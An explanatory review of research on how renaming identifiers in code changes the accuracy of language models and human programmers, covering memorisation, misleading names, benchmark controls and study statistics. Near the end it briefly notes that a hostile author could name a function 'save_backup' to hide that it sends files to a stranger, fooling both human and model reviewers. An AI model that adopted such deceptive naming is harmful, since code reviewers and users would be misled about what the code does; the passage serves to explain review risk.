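Renaming the identifiers in a test can lower a model's score for several reasons, though researchers often treat the drop as a measure of how much the model relied on names. The model may have lost a useful cue, or a false one may have misled it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares neutral with misleading names, which helps to separate these two effects. The new text may also be unfamiliar or hard to follow, or the model may have memorised the answer to the original question and fail to recognise the question in its new form.

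### Four causes of a lower score

Suppose a model correctly answers that `sum_list([1, 2, 4])` returns 7, then gets the same question wrong after renaming.

A model that scores lower after renaming may have lost a useful cue. It could infer from the name `sum_list` what kind of answer to expect, which helped it catch arithmetic mistakes, but `func0` gives no such hint.

A false cue may have misled it. If the function is now called `find_max`, the model may answer 4.

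The new names may be hard to tell apart, as they are here:

```python
def lI1l(lIl1):
    l1Il = 0
    for l1lI in lIl1:
        l1Il = l1Il + l1lI
    return l1Il
```

A reader who confuses the running total with the current number may answer 8, which the function did return after the careless renaming of `total` to `number`. Names can also make code harder to read simply because they are strange.

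Finally, the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out. If its training data contained this function with this input, it may have recalled the 7 when it saw the original names but not the new ones. Such a model might still answer 7 with the original names if someone changed the input to [1, 2, 5], which sums to 8.

| Cause of the fall | New names that should do most harm | Other changes that should lower the score | Typical wrong answer |
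|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cue | Any that remove the meaning | Few, if the names stay | None in particular |
| False cue | Misleading names | Few, if the names stay | The one the name suggests |
| Unfamiliar or confusable text | Look-alike or strange names | Other unusual rewrites of the code | A mix-up of variables |
| Lost memory | Any, even accurate synonyms | New inputs | The old answer |

A lower score reflects reliance on what names mean only if renaming removed a useful cue or added a false one. Several causes can act at once, and it is especially hard to tell whether the score fell because the text was unfamiliar or because renaming disrupted the model's recall of memorized code. For example, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) renamed variables to reduce the overlap between its test and the models' training data, but this also made the code less "natural", meaning that the models gave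 it a lower probability.

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorisation by comparing how predictable a model finds the original text and several rewritten versions. The method creates these versions by replacing names with reasonable alternatives, such as `numbers` for `nums`, and writing new test inputs. If the model finds the original more predictable than every rewritten version, the method classifies it as seen in training.

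To test a method for detecting which code samples a model has seen, researchers trained two models further on half of a set of samples. After one pass through the data, the method distinguished seen from unseen samples with 75 per cent accuracy for one model and 70 per cent for the other, where guessing would give about 50. Memorisation can therefore make the original code easier for a model than the renamed version, even when the new names are just as informative.

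But before the extra training, they had removed every sample whose original version was already the most predictable. The models may have memorised some of those samples earlier, while other samples may have had the most natural names. The method would flag both kinds in ordinary use. So a preference for the original text is weak evidence of memorisation, for much the same reason that it is weak evidence of reliance on names.

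### Output prediction with four kinds of new names

Le and colleagues, whose summarisation results appeared earlier, also tested output prediction, where the code determines the answer. They kept only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 Python classes and 96 contest solutions. They told each model to work step by step and had it answer five times.

The researchers replaced the names with neutral placeholders, look-alike strings, terms from unrelated fields (such as `adrenaline_fd`) or misleading names. These are the average shares of correct answers on the contest code.

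| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues give 11111111 as an example of a look-alike string. A Python name can't begin with a digit, so the names they used presumably mix digits with similar letters, as in the earlier example.

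Misleading names did the least harm on average. They lowered scores by 3 points, compared with 7 for neutral names, 9 for terms from unrelated fields and 14 for look-alike strings. GPT-4o lost less than 1 point with misleading names. This suggests that false cues were not the main problem. Look-alike strings did the most harm to all four models, although they remove hardly any more information than placeholders such as `var1`. The extra loss probably occurs because the names are hard to tell apart.

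The terms from unrelated fields are easy to tell apart, so their effect needs another explanation. Unfamiliar text may be harder to process, and `adrenaline_fd` is strange in a contest solution, whereas a name like `compute_max` is false but looks normal in a program. The results for the classes don't support this explanation, because terms from unrelated fields lowered scores there by only 2 points on average, while neutral and misleading names lowered them by about 4 each.

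On the classes, look-alike strings again lowered scores the most on average, by 9 points, but more than half of that drop came from DeepSeek V3, which fell from 90.0 to 69.3 per cent. GPT-4o lost 2 points with look-alike strings and 6 with neutral names. There are 37 classes, so each is worth 2.7 points, and GPT-4o's loss of 6 points amounts to between two and three classes.

In other experiments, the kinds of names ranked differently by how much harm they did. Guzmán Lorenzo cites earlier work on models similar to CodeBERT, where misleading or shuffled names did more harm than random strings. The small reasoning models described earlier also did worse with misleading names than with neutral ones. Misleading names can therefore affect this task, but they don't explain most of the harm that renaming did to GPT-4o on contest code.

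### Old answers to new questions

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names were triggering memorised answers. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program and made sure the correct outputs differed from the old ones. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, where a match could easily be a coincidence. Then they counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input.

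On the contest code, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, respectively, and DeepSeek V3 never did.

The researchers conclude that names prompt models to recall memorised outputs, and that existing tests therefore overstate how well models reason about code. Their counts suggest that the original names made GPT-4o and Llama 4 more likely to repeat an old answer. But the paper doesn't report the number of new inputs, so it isn't clear what share of them 13 is. It also doesn't report the models' accuracy on the new inputs, which would show how much memory had raised their original scores.

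Lost memorization also doesn't explain GPT-4o's scores. Misleading names removed more of the old answers than look-alike strings did, but they barely changed its accuracy on the original inputs, while look-alike strings lowered it by 14 points. If lost memorization were the main cause, misleading names should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

The paper's tables also don't fully support some of its other conclusions. Le and colleagues write that scores on contest code fell by more than 20 to 30 per cent in several settings. Only one of the 16 drops in the table above exceeds 20 points. Two exceed 20 per cent of the original score, both for Llama 4 Maverick.

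The abstract also describes a consistent drop in performance on tasks about execution, while the conclusion describes it as largely unchanged. The results lie between these descriptions. Across both collections, accuracy fell in 31 of 32 comparisons, which is hard to dismiss as chance even though the comparisons reuse the same programs. But the drop was under 10 points in 24 of them.

### A fall that names cannot explain

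*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested newer models and changed several things separately. It used CRUXEval, the same 800 short Python functions to which Lam and colleagues added false comments.

For the renaming test, the researchers compiled a list of identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and gave each function new names drawn at random from it, favouring common ones. The new names were therefore ordinary but usually irrelevant to the code. In a separate test, they kept the names and rewrote the code in other ways, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or adding code that never runs. They also tested the original code with new inputs and, separately, with the original inputs and a new prompt. This prompt told the models to track the type and value of each variable and to consider that the code might raise an error.

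| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Only the names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| The form of the code, but not the names | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Only the inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Only the prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the functions, on which the models' original scores were almost the same as on the full set.

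Names may have contributed a little to GPT-5.2's 23-point loss after renaming, but they can't be the main cause. The model also lost 20 points when only the inputs changed and 23 when only the prompt changed. If the original names had been the main reason for its high score, it should have kept that score in both of those tests, where the names were still there. Without these comparisons, the loss after renaming would look like strong evidence that the model relied on names.

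The new inputs don't seem to have been much harder than the old ones. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on them, and GPT-5 Nano's score barely changed. The other models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of them gained or lost less than 3 points.

All 14 models scored lower after renaming, by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.8 points excluding GPT-5.2. The scores in the paper's text sometimes differ from those in its table by a point or two, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

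### How much the original names could have helped

The original names in this test are not very informative. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) calls every function `f`. The variables in its examples have names such as `text`, `nums` and `s`, which suggest a type but seldom what the function does.

Gu and colleagues measured what these names contribute by replacing them with `x0`, `x1` and so on in part of the test. Three Code Llama models lost 2.0 to 2.4 points on output prediction, but gained 0.9 to 1.5 points when the task was to find an input that produces a given output. The researchers expect a score to vary by 1.5 points depending on which functions are chosen, and these changes are not much larger. The models were weak by current standards, but renaming removes the same information whichever model is tested.

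One of the names may even have been harmful:

```python
def f(prefix, s):
    return str.removeprefix(prefix, s)
```

The function removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, although the names suggest the opposite. When `prefix` is "hymi" and `s` is a longer word beginning with "hymi", there is nothing to remove, so the function returns "hymi". GPT-4 instead removed "hymi" from the longer word, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the name `prefix` misled it. Replacing that name with one such as `x0` might have helped GPT-4.

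### Reasoning settings and a suspiciously high score

Spiess and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro through the companies' APIs with the default settings, because many developers use them that way. But the models' defaults differ in how much reasoning they allow. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model's default reasoning effort is "none", and prompt wording matters at this setting. Gemini 3 Pro defaults to its high thinking level, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The standard prompt also told the models not to output any extra information, so GPT-5.2 had little chance to trace the code in its answer.

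This makes a direct comparison between the two models unfair, because Gemini may not have relied on names any less than GPT-5.2 would have at the same setting. Gemini's small loss after renaming does show that a model with room to reason can do very well on short functions with irrelevant names.

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, was steadier than GPT-5.2. They hypothesise that it may be a quantised version of GPT-5, one that stores its numbers with less precision, but they don't know how OpenAI built it. Earlier research has linked quantisation to less overfitting and greater robustness. A difference in reasoning is a simpler explanation, since GPT-5 Nano predates the "none" setting and probably reasoned before answering.

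Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5.2's score of 99 per cent on the unchanged test. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 63 per cent when it answered at once and 82 per cent when it worked step by step. A score of 76 to 80 per cent is about what one would expect from a newer model without reasoning. The near-perfect score is strange, and GPT-5.2 achieved it only when the names, code, inputs and prompt were all original.

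Memorisation could produce such a pattern, because the functions have been public since January 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025. But a model that had memorised the functions and their outputs should still do somewhat better on the old inputs when the prompt changes. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2 per cent on the old inputs and 76.0 on the new ones. Either its recall depended on the exact wording of the published prompt, or the original run differed from the others in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

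Some of the loss from the new prompt came from GPT-5.2 predicting errors that didn't occur, which Spiess and colleagues found in about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously answered correctly. They could not explain the rest of the loss. Running the model again with reasoning turned on would help explain it, as would counting how often it gave an old answer to a new input.

The prompt had an even larger effect on inputs that did make a function fail. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15 per cent of cases with the original prompt, which doesn't mention errors. It was right in 81 per cent after the researchers mentioned errors in the prompt and included an example, without changing the programs or their names.

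### Controls for a renaming experiment

Before researchers attribute a fall in score to reliance on names, they need to rule out the other causes.

1. They should compare several kinds of new names, including accurate synonyms, and make the names similar in length and equally easy to tell apart. If synonyms lower the score as much as placeholders do, lost meaning is probably not the cause. When Shen and colleagues had models complete functions, replacements of similar meaning did more harm than neutral names to all four models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 88 per cent to 76 with similar names but only to 84 with neutral ones. The researchers suggest that the similar names may have brought in associations of their own.

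2. They should also edit the code without changing any names. Shen and colleagues did this by adding code that never runs. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching functions to descriptions fell from 78 to 64 per cent, although every name was still there. The three stronger models lost less than 1 point each, so their losses after renaming are better evidence about names.

3. They should keep the original names and change the inputs, then count how often the model gives an old answer. Programs written after the model's training ended provide a further check, provided that nobody copied them from older code.

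4. They should try several prompts, report how much reasoning each model could do, and use comparable settings when they compare models. Shen and colleagues tried four prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo. Its accuracy with the original names ranged from 69 to 78 per cent, but under every prompt it did best with the original names and worst with misleading ones.

5. They should check how informative the original names are, for example by measuring how well someone can answer from the names alone. They should also report whether the code settles each question.

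6. They should examine the wrong answers and count how many match what a false name suggests.

7. They need enough programs to distinguish an effect from chance. The variation of 1.5 points that Gu and colleagues found with 800 functions would grow to about 4 points with 96 programs and 7 with 37. Testing the same programs before and after renaming reduces this problem, because researchers can look only at the questions where a model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Spiess and colleagues used a test of this kind. GPT-5.2's loss after renaming was far too large to be chance, while Gemini 3 Pro's loss of just under 1 point was not statistically significant.

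## How human programmers are misled, and whether models err alike

Experiments on people need the same controls as experiments on models but are harder to run. Researchers can ask a model about `sum_list` under five sets of names without its earlier answers affecting the later ones. A person who has worked out what the function does will probably recognise it whatever its names, so researchers have to show the different versions to different people. That takes many participants, and most of these studies had few.

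### What experienced readers expect

Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), proposed that expert programmers use their knowledge of plans, which are stock fragments of code for common jobs, and of the conventions programmers follow when combining these fragments into programs. One such plan is to set a variable to zero and add each item to it in a loop. The main evidence, which Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz summarise in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (1993), is that experienced programmers had trouble understanding programs written in an unusual way. A program can therefore run correctly and still be hard for an expert to read, because it departs from the habits that usually make reading quick.

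Researchers call the features that trigger such expectations beacons. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, define a beacon as code that indicates what the program does, beyond the code's own immediate job. They cite an experiment by Gellenbeck and colleagues in which both procedure and variable names worked as beacons. A familiar structure, such as a running total inside a loop, can also be a beacon. In the summing function called `find_max`, the running total is an accurate beacon, but the name is a misleading one.

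Beacons, the meaningful cues in code, save programmers effort. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes brain-scanning experiments by Siegmund and colleagues in which programmers predicted the output of short programs. The relevant brain areas were less active when the code contained these cues than when programmers had to work out the code statement by statement.

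Fix and colleagues compared what professionals and beginners learn from reading a program with meaningful names. They gave an undocumented 135-line Pascal program to 20 professionals, with a median of seven years' experience, and 20 students who had recently finished a first course in Pascal. After 15 minutes the researchers took the program away and asked questions about it.

| What the question asked for | Professionals | Students | Highest possible score |
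|---|---|---|---|
| The goals of the whole program | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7 |
| The goals of two particular procedures | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| How those two procedures worked | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Which names stood for the same data in different places | 3.6 | 1.4 | 7 |

The students described the goals of the whole program almost as well as the professionals did, and that gap, unlike the other three, was not statistically significant. Fix and colleagues had expected this, because a reader can often pick up a program's main goals from its names but has to read more closely to connect those goals to particular lines. But they did not test a version without meaningful names, so the experiment can't show that the students got the goals from the names.

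The last row of the table covers something close to renaming. When one procedure passes data to another, the second often uses a different name for it, and a reader who understands the program should recognise the data under both names. The professionals were much better at this but scored only about half the marks. They had to answer from memory, so they would presumably have done better with the program in front of them.

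Fix and colleagues also describe a study by Pennington in which the most skilled experts tied their guesses about a program's function to specific pieces of its code. Some of the less skilled experts made many guesses from variable names and similar cues without working out what the code did. Most reading starts with guessing from names, so their mistake was to stop there.

### Real names that misled professionals

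Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries. The developers all worked for one company in Israel and had 3 to 20 years' experience. The researchers replaced every method's name with `xxx`, so that only the variables could give hints. For each method, some developers saw the real variable names from the start. The others first saw single letters in place of the variable names, then the real names of either the parameters or the local variables, and finally the rest. They had up to ten minutes for each stage.

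| Method | Real names from the start | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5 to 8 minutes | 7 to 19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2 to 7 minutes | 12.5 to 22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6 to 15 minutes | 15 to 18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5 to 6.5 minutes | 5 to 11 minutes |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5 to 10 minutes, 2 of 4 wrong | 8 to 12 minutes, none wrong |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | One wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | Similar times, none wrong |

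The real names helped with the first three methods, where the differences in time were statistically significant. They also helped people notice what the code did. The `reverse` method reverses part of a list but leaves out the item at the end position, so the code subtracts 1. All six developers who started with single-letter names missed the exclusion, although it was visible in the code, until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. One said he had seen the subtraction from the start but had not treated it correctly.

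With `replaceChars`, by contrast, the names misled developers. The method takes a text and two strings, and replaces each character of the first string with the character in the same position in the second. Given "hello", "lo" and "01", it changes every "l" to "0" and every "o" to "1", which gives "he001". Three of the four developers who saw the parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` at the start thought the method replaced one whole string with another, which would give "hel01". They said this was fairly clear from the parameters and only needed checking. One changed his mind after reading further, but the other two kept the wrong answer.

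In `abbreviateMiddle`, the variable `targetSting` (the typo is in the real code) holds a number, not a string. Developers also asked what the parameter `length` was the length of.

Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, a thesis on the same experiment, concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless letters. The experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, because the developers who began with letters later saw the real names too. With `replaceChars`, the first batch of names was always enough for them to understand the method. They saw the same awkward names as the other group, but only after spending some time on the code, so the names may have misled people mainly because they came first. The numbers are also tiny, and the researchers ran no statistical test on this method because half the answers in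 one group were wrong.

Three methods out of six is a poor estimate of how often names mislead in ordinary software. Avidan and Feitelson left out many candidates that were trivial or whose purpose was easy to guess, which would tend to remove well-named code. However, they did not choose these six methods for their bad names, and they warn that such names are probably not uncommon.

### Fifty students and three kinds of names

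Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions in Python or JavaScript. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. They prepared several versions of each of 20 functions, and no student saw the same function twice.

The students were right 40.5 per cent of the time with the original variable names, 38.7 per cent with uninformative names and 38.0 per cent with misleading ones. Each figure is based on 106 to 131 answers, so a difference would have to be about 12 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The difference between original and misleading names was only 2.4 points, so misleading names could have lowered accuracy considerably, had no effect or even raised it.

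Changing the structure of the code seems to have hurt the students' performance more than changing the names. The students scored 34.1 per cent when the researchers broke up the order of the steps but kept the variable names, and 31.1 per cent when the researchers also replaced the names. But Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ceccato and colleagues in which simple disguises such as renaming could hinder people more than some complicated ones.

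The design limited how much names could help or mislead. Even in the version with original variable names, the function was called `myFunct`, so the students never saw the name that would have told them the most. The misleading names were taken at random from other programs. One function, which builds a sequence by adding the three previous numbers, was named `smoothArea`. Unlike a name such as `find_max`, that name doesn't lead a reader to expect a particular answer.

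For the input 14, that function returns 927. Only one of the 12 answers for the versions with original or misleading names was correct. Most of the wrong answers were close to the input, such as 12 and 15, or were small numbers from the better-known Fibonacci sequence, such as 3 and 5. The misleading name is very unlikely to have suggested these answers, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as guesses by students who never switched to careful tracing.

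Renaming did slow the students down. They took 140 seconds on average with the original names and about a minute longer with the altered versions. The extra time seems to have mattered most with misleading names, where correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages. With most other versions, correct answers tended to be quicker.

This would fit with quick readers believing the names and slower ones tracing the code. However, the students chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful or more able. And in JavaScript, the slowest answers to the versions with misleading names were almost all wrong, probably because those students were stuck.

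The overall averages also combine opposite results from the two languages. In JavaScript, the students got 29 of 67 answers right with the original names but only 10 of 47 with uninformative ones. In Python, they went from 24 of 64 to 31 of 59. The fall in JavaScript is hard to attribute to chance, but the rise in Python could well be chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty assumptions, and that students read the code more carefully without them. That is possible, but the functions and renaming tools also differed between the two languages, so the contrast may have little to do with the languages or with how students use names in them.

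### How much the experienced students' result can bear

Le and colleagues (the team that tested small reasoning models) divided the same students' answers by experience. Strikingly, the most experienced group scored highest with misleading names, at 55.6 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent with uninformative names and 40.5 per cent with the original ones. Beginners fell from 34.2 per cent with the original names to 26.3 per cent with misleading ones, and the middle group fell from 45.1 to 37.5 per cent. Le and colleagues call the most experienced group experts, and suggest that experts rely less on names than on the structure of the code.

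These "experts" were undergraduates who reported a year or more of experience. Of the 50 students, 15 reported this for Python and 11 for JavaScript, with six in both groups, so there were at most 20 "experts". The percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones. At the same success rate as with the original names, the group would have got about 11 of those 27 right, so the effect amounts to four answers.

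If the names made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. It is also the most striking of 12 comparisons (three groups of students, each with four altered versions of the code), and we would expect at least one such gap among 12. The group's score with misleading names also differed sharply between programming languages, with 11 of 16 answers right in Python but only 4 of 11 in JavaScript.

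A plausible explanation for the result is that experienced readers may notice that the names make no sense, distrust them, and trace the code. Pennington's best experts, who tied their guesses to the code, could probably do this. But four answers from a group of students can't establish this explanation, and the professionals in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment show that experience does not always protect a reader.

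### The same tasks given to models

Le and colleagues gave seven models every version of the students' functions. Four were trained to reason at length before answering, and the other three were ordinary instruction-following or coding models. All were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers first tested whether models and students found the same items hard. They compared the orderings of items from easiest to hardest using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three, which is no better than chance.

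A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 is modest, but a much higher one was hardly possible. The students gave 600 answers to 100 items, or about six per item, which gives only a rough estimate of how hard each item was for people. The reasoning models seem to have shared some of the students' difficulties.

That does not show that the names caused those difficulties, because the comparison covered every version of the code, including those with a broken-up structure, and a long function with many steps is harder for anyone. Nor did a model have to answer well to match the students' ordering. Phi-4 Mini matched it best but answered at most 6 per cent of the questions correctly in any version. Its few successes presumably fell on the easiest items, which were also easy for people.

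Comparing scores for each set of names is a more direct test of whether people and models use names in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best-scoring models.

| Language and reader | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript: students | 43 | 21 | 26 |
| JavaScript: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| JavaScript: SmolLM3-3B | 40 | 45 | 26 |
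| Python: students | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| Python: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Python: SmolLM3-3B | 50 | 43 | 42 |

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the scores of the students and both models by 14 to 20 points. Uninformative names in JavaScript halved the students' score but did not lower either model's, so the models did worse only when the new names had a meaning of their own. In Python, the students' scores rose with both kinds of new names, while the models' scores stayed level or fell. If people and models used names in the same way, their scores should have moved together more closely.

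No model showed a rise like that of the experienced students. DeepSeek-Coder came closest, rising from 9 to 13 per cent with both kinds of new names. The students' rise may well have been luck, so its absence in the models is not good evidence of a real difference between models and experts.

The students and the models differed more clearly in how much extra effort the new names caused. The students took about 40 per cent longer over altered code. On a separate set of tasks, Le and colleagues found that the models' reasoning, when it led to a correct answer, averaged 911 tokens with the original names, 925 with uninformative names and 962 with misleading ones, an increase of at most 6 per cent. The comparison is loose because both the tasks and the measures of effort differed. Still, these models seem to have traced misleadingly named code in much the same way as any other code.

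Le and colleagues also looked for the kind of confident mistake that the developers made with `replaceChars`. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. Compared with uninformative names, misleading names did not generally make the models more confident in their wrong answers; confidence was higher for 24 of 50 tasks and lower for 26.

We can infer little from this about the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro got 98 per cent of outputs right in the renaming test by Spiess and colleagues. The students got about 40 per cent right on different functions, but the gap is too wide for the difference in functions to explain all of it.

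### Surprise, brain activity and comprehension tests

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared people and models without using their answers. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, they used a model to measure how unexpected each token was in short Java programs, and compared this with recordings of 24 programmers' eye movements and brain activity as they read the same programs. The recordings came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues.

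Half of the programs contained a legal but confusing construct. For example, `R = 3 + V1++` uses the value of `V1` and then increases it by one, which the clear version does in two lines. When people encounter a plausible but unexpected word in natural language, a particular brain signal grows stronger about 600 milliseconds later. Bergum and colleagues had found the same signal when programmers looked at the confusing constructs.

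Abdelsalam and colleagues found that the signal was stronger where the surprisal of the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was higher, meaning that it gave the code a lower probability. The rank correlation was 0.47 for the confusing constructs but only 0.05 for the clear versions. A model's surprisal can therefore help predict where code will trouble people, at least when the code contains something odd.

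The experiment did not test names, since its sample programs use placeholders such as `V1` and `R` throughout. When the researchers used surprise to search for confusing passages automatically, they left out identifiers, because a name near the start of a program is always hard to predict, whether or not it is confusing. Being surprised is also different from being misled. A reader who finds an addition inside `find_max` should be surprised and start to doubt the name, and the two developers who misread `replaceChars` did so because they were not surprised enough.

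Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an experiment by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan in which programmers answered questions about differently written snippets of code that behaved the same. They were slower and less accurate on the versions that a language model found less predictable. A behaviour-preserving change can evidently lower people's scores as well as models', even when it introduces no false names.

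Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, asked whether models understand the same code as people do. They used results from 63 students and professionals who had read Java code from real projects and answered questions about it. A person counted as understanding a piece of code if they answered at least half of the questions about it correctly. The researchers then put the same questions to nine models and had the models summarise each piece of code many times, reasoning that a model that understands code will describe it consistently.

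They conclude that models' understanding aligns most closely with that of professional developers, but their results give this little support. One of their measures compares a model's summary with one written by a stronger model. On that measure, seven of the nine models had exactly the same F1 score for agreement with professionals (86.4) and exactly the same score for agreement with undergraduates (59.2). Labelling every piece of code "understandable" without reading it would produce these scores if the professionals had understood about 76 per cent of the code and the undergraduates about 42 per cent. Most of these models did label everything that way in the comparison with all readers together.

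A fairer measure is how often a model ranks a piece of code that people understood above one that they didn't. Guessing would get this right half the time, and for readers in general the models mostly did little better or worse. The results for professionals were somewhat better, up to about 74 per cent, but only for the best combinations of model and cut-off. The study also didn't rename anything in the code, so even a strong match would not have shown that names mislead people and models in the same way.

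### Whether "people do it too" is a defence

A defender of the models may argue that people also make mistakes when names are missing or false, so a model that does the same is not flawed.

A reader who makes a mistake after names are changed may still understand programs. The two developers who misread `replaceChars` can read Java, just as the students who misjudged oddly spaced equations knew the order of operations.

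A mistake that is common among people can still be a flaw in a model. People often forget to carry a digit when adding long columns of numbers, but a calculator that did so would be defective. To judge a model's mistake, we need to know why people make it and whether the same reason applies to the model.

Two readers may make the same error because they share a sensible strategy. The developers who saw real names understood `reverse` and `indexOfAny` much faster than those who began with letters, so it made sense for them to start from the names. This strategy usually works but sometimes gives a wrong first impression, as it did with `replaceChars`. A reader can reasonably rely on that impression when the effort of tracing the code outweighs the likely harm from a mistake.

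Models and human programmers may also share a weakness. Three developers formed the same wrong impression of `replaceChars`, and although all three had the evidence to correct it, only one did. The other two had plenty of time and were trying to find out exactly what the method did, so saving effort doesn't excuse their mistake. They seem to have read the code with their first guess in mind and seen what they expected. A model that does this has copied a human failing, and sharing it with people doesn't make the model rational.

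People and models can also give the same wrong answer for different reasons. A student who adds up a long sequence by hand will lose track of the numbers, and it's understandable if they then guess. Le and colleagues gave their models an extra item to remember while they worked, and it made almost no difference, which suggests that these models weren't limited by memory. If its instructions allow, a model can also write every intermediate value in its answer and reread it, so limited memory doesn't excuse a model's guess as it does a student's.

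Programmers at work can also check code in ways that these experiments prevented. Nguyen and colleagues banned tools and conversation, and Avidan and Feitelson's developers could not run the code. A programmer who doubts `find_max` can normally run it on [1, 2, 3] and see that it returns 6. If a function called `is_even` accepts only odd numbers, the programmer can ask a colleague whether the name or the code is wrong. Laboratory results therefore overstate how often false names would mislead a competent programmer who has time to check.

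The exaggeration is probably smaller than it sounds, because people have to notice that they need to check. In the data that Rong and colleagues used, people said they understood the code in 69.5 per cent of cases, but answered at least half of the questions correctly in only 50.2 per cent. A person who feels sure of what the code does has no reason to run it. Coding agents can run programs too, and unlike a busy programmer they can do it every time. A comparison between people and models would be misleading if only one side had the tools and time to check.

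How reassuring the comparison is also depends on which people it includes. A model that did as well as these undergraduates would be wrong about 60 per cent of the time, which would make it a poor code reviewer even if its mistakes resembled human ones. When one model predicts nearly every output correctly despite irrelevant names, the difficulty of reading code without helpful names can't explain another model's failure on similar functions.

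The argument that people make the same mistakes is weakest when a model is used as a second reader. Suppose a human reviewer and a model each miss 10 per cent of the functions whose names conceal what they do. Together they will miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent if the same names fool both, in which case the model adds nothing. A hostile author might call a function `save_backup` to hide that it sends files to a stranger. The reviewer then needs a tool that is not fooled by the name, so the model's failure is worse if people would make the same mistake.

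Le and colleagues argue that developers can more easily supervise a model whose difficulties resemble their own, because its reasoning and failures will be easier to inspect. This may be true when a person is checking the model's work line by line. But the similarity doesn't help supervisors catch mistakes they would also have made, and Le and colleagues also warn that attackers could use harmless-looking names to exploit the blind spots that people and models share.

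A shared weakness would be useful for one job, finding code that will confuse people. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest that tools could use a model's surprise to find such code so that programmers can rewrite it. If a model misread `replaceChars` in the way the developers did, its error could show the library's authors that the parameter names need changing. The model's users would still want a different reader, or a test run, to find out what the method does.

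## What a robustness test should require of a model

When renaming a program's identifiers changes a model's answer, researchers have to decide whether to count the change against the model. If a function named `find_max` returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3]`, a model that answers 3 is wrong. But if `tax_due` becomes `func0` and the model's summary no longer mentions tax, the new summary may be what a careful reader would write. Published tests differ on which changes count as errors, often with no justification given.

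### Four standards

The strictest standard requires a model to give the same answer under every consistent renaming. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) adopt it in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, writing that a truly robust model would vary very little across equivalent versions of a program. Spiess and colleagues similarly hold that anyone who maintains a program must be able to predict its behaviour consistently, however it is written.

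The best argument for this standard is that a tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Drăgoi (2026) describes the general method, metamorphic testing, in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. If a model predicts different outputs for two equivalent programs, the tester knows without running either program that the model has made a mistake.

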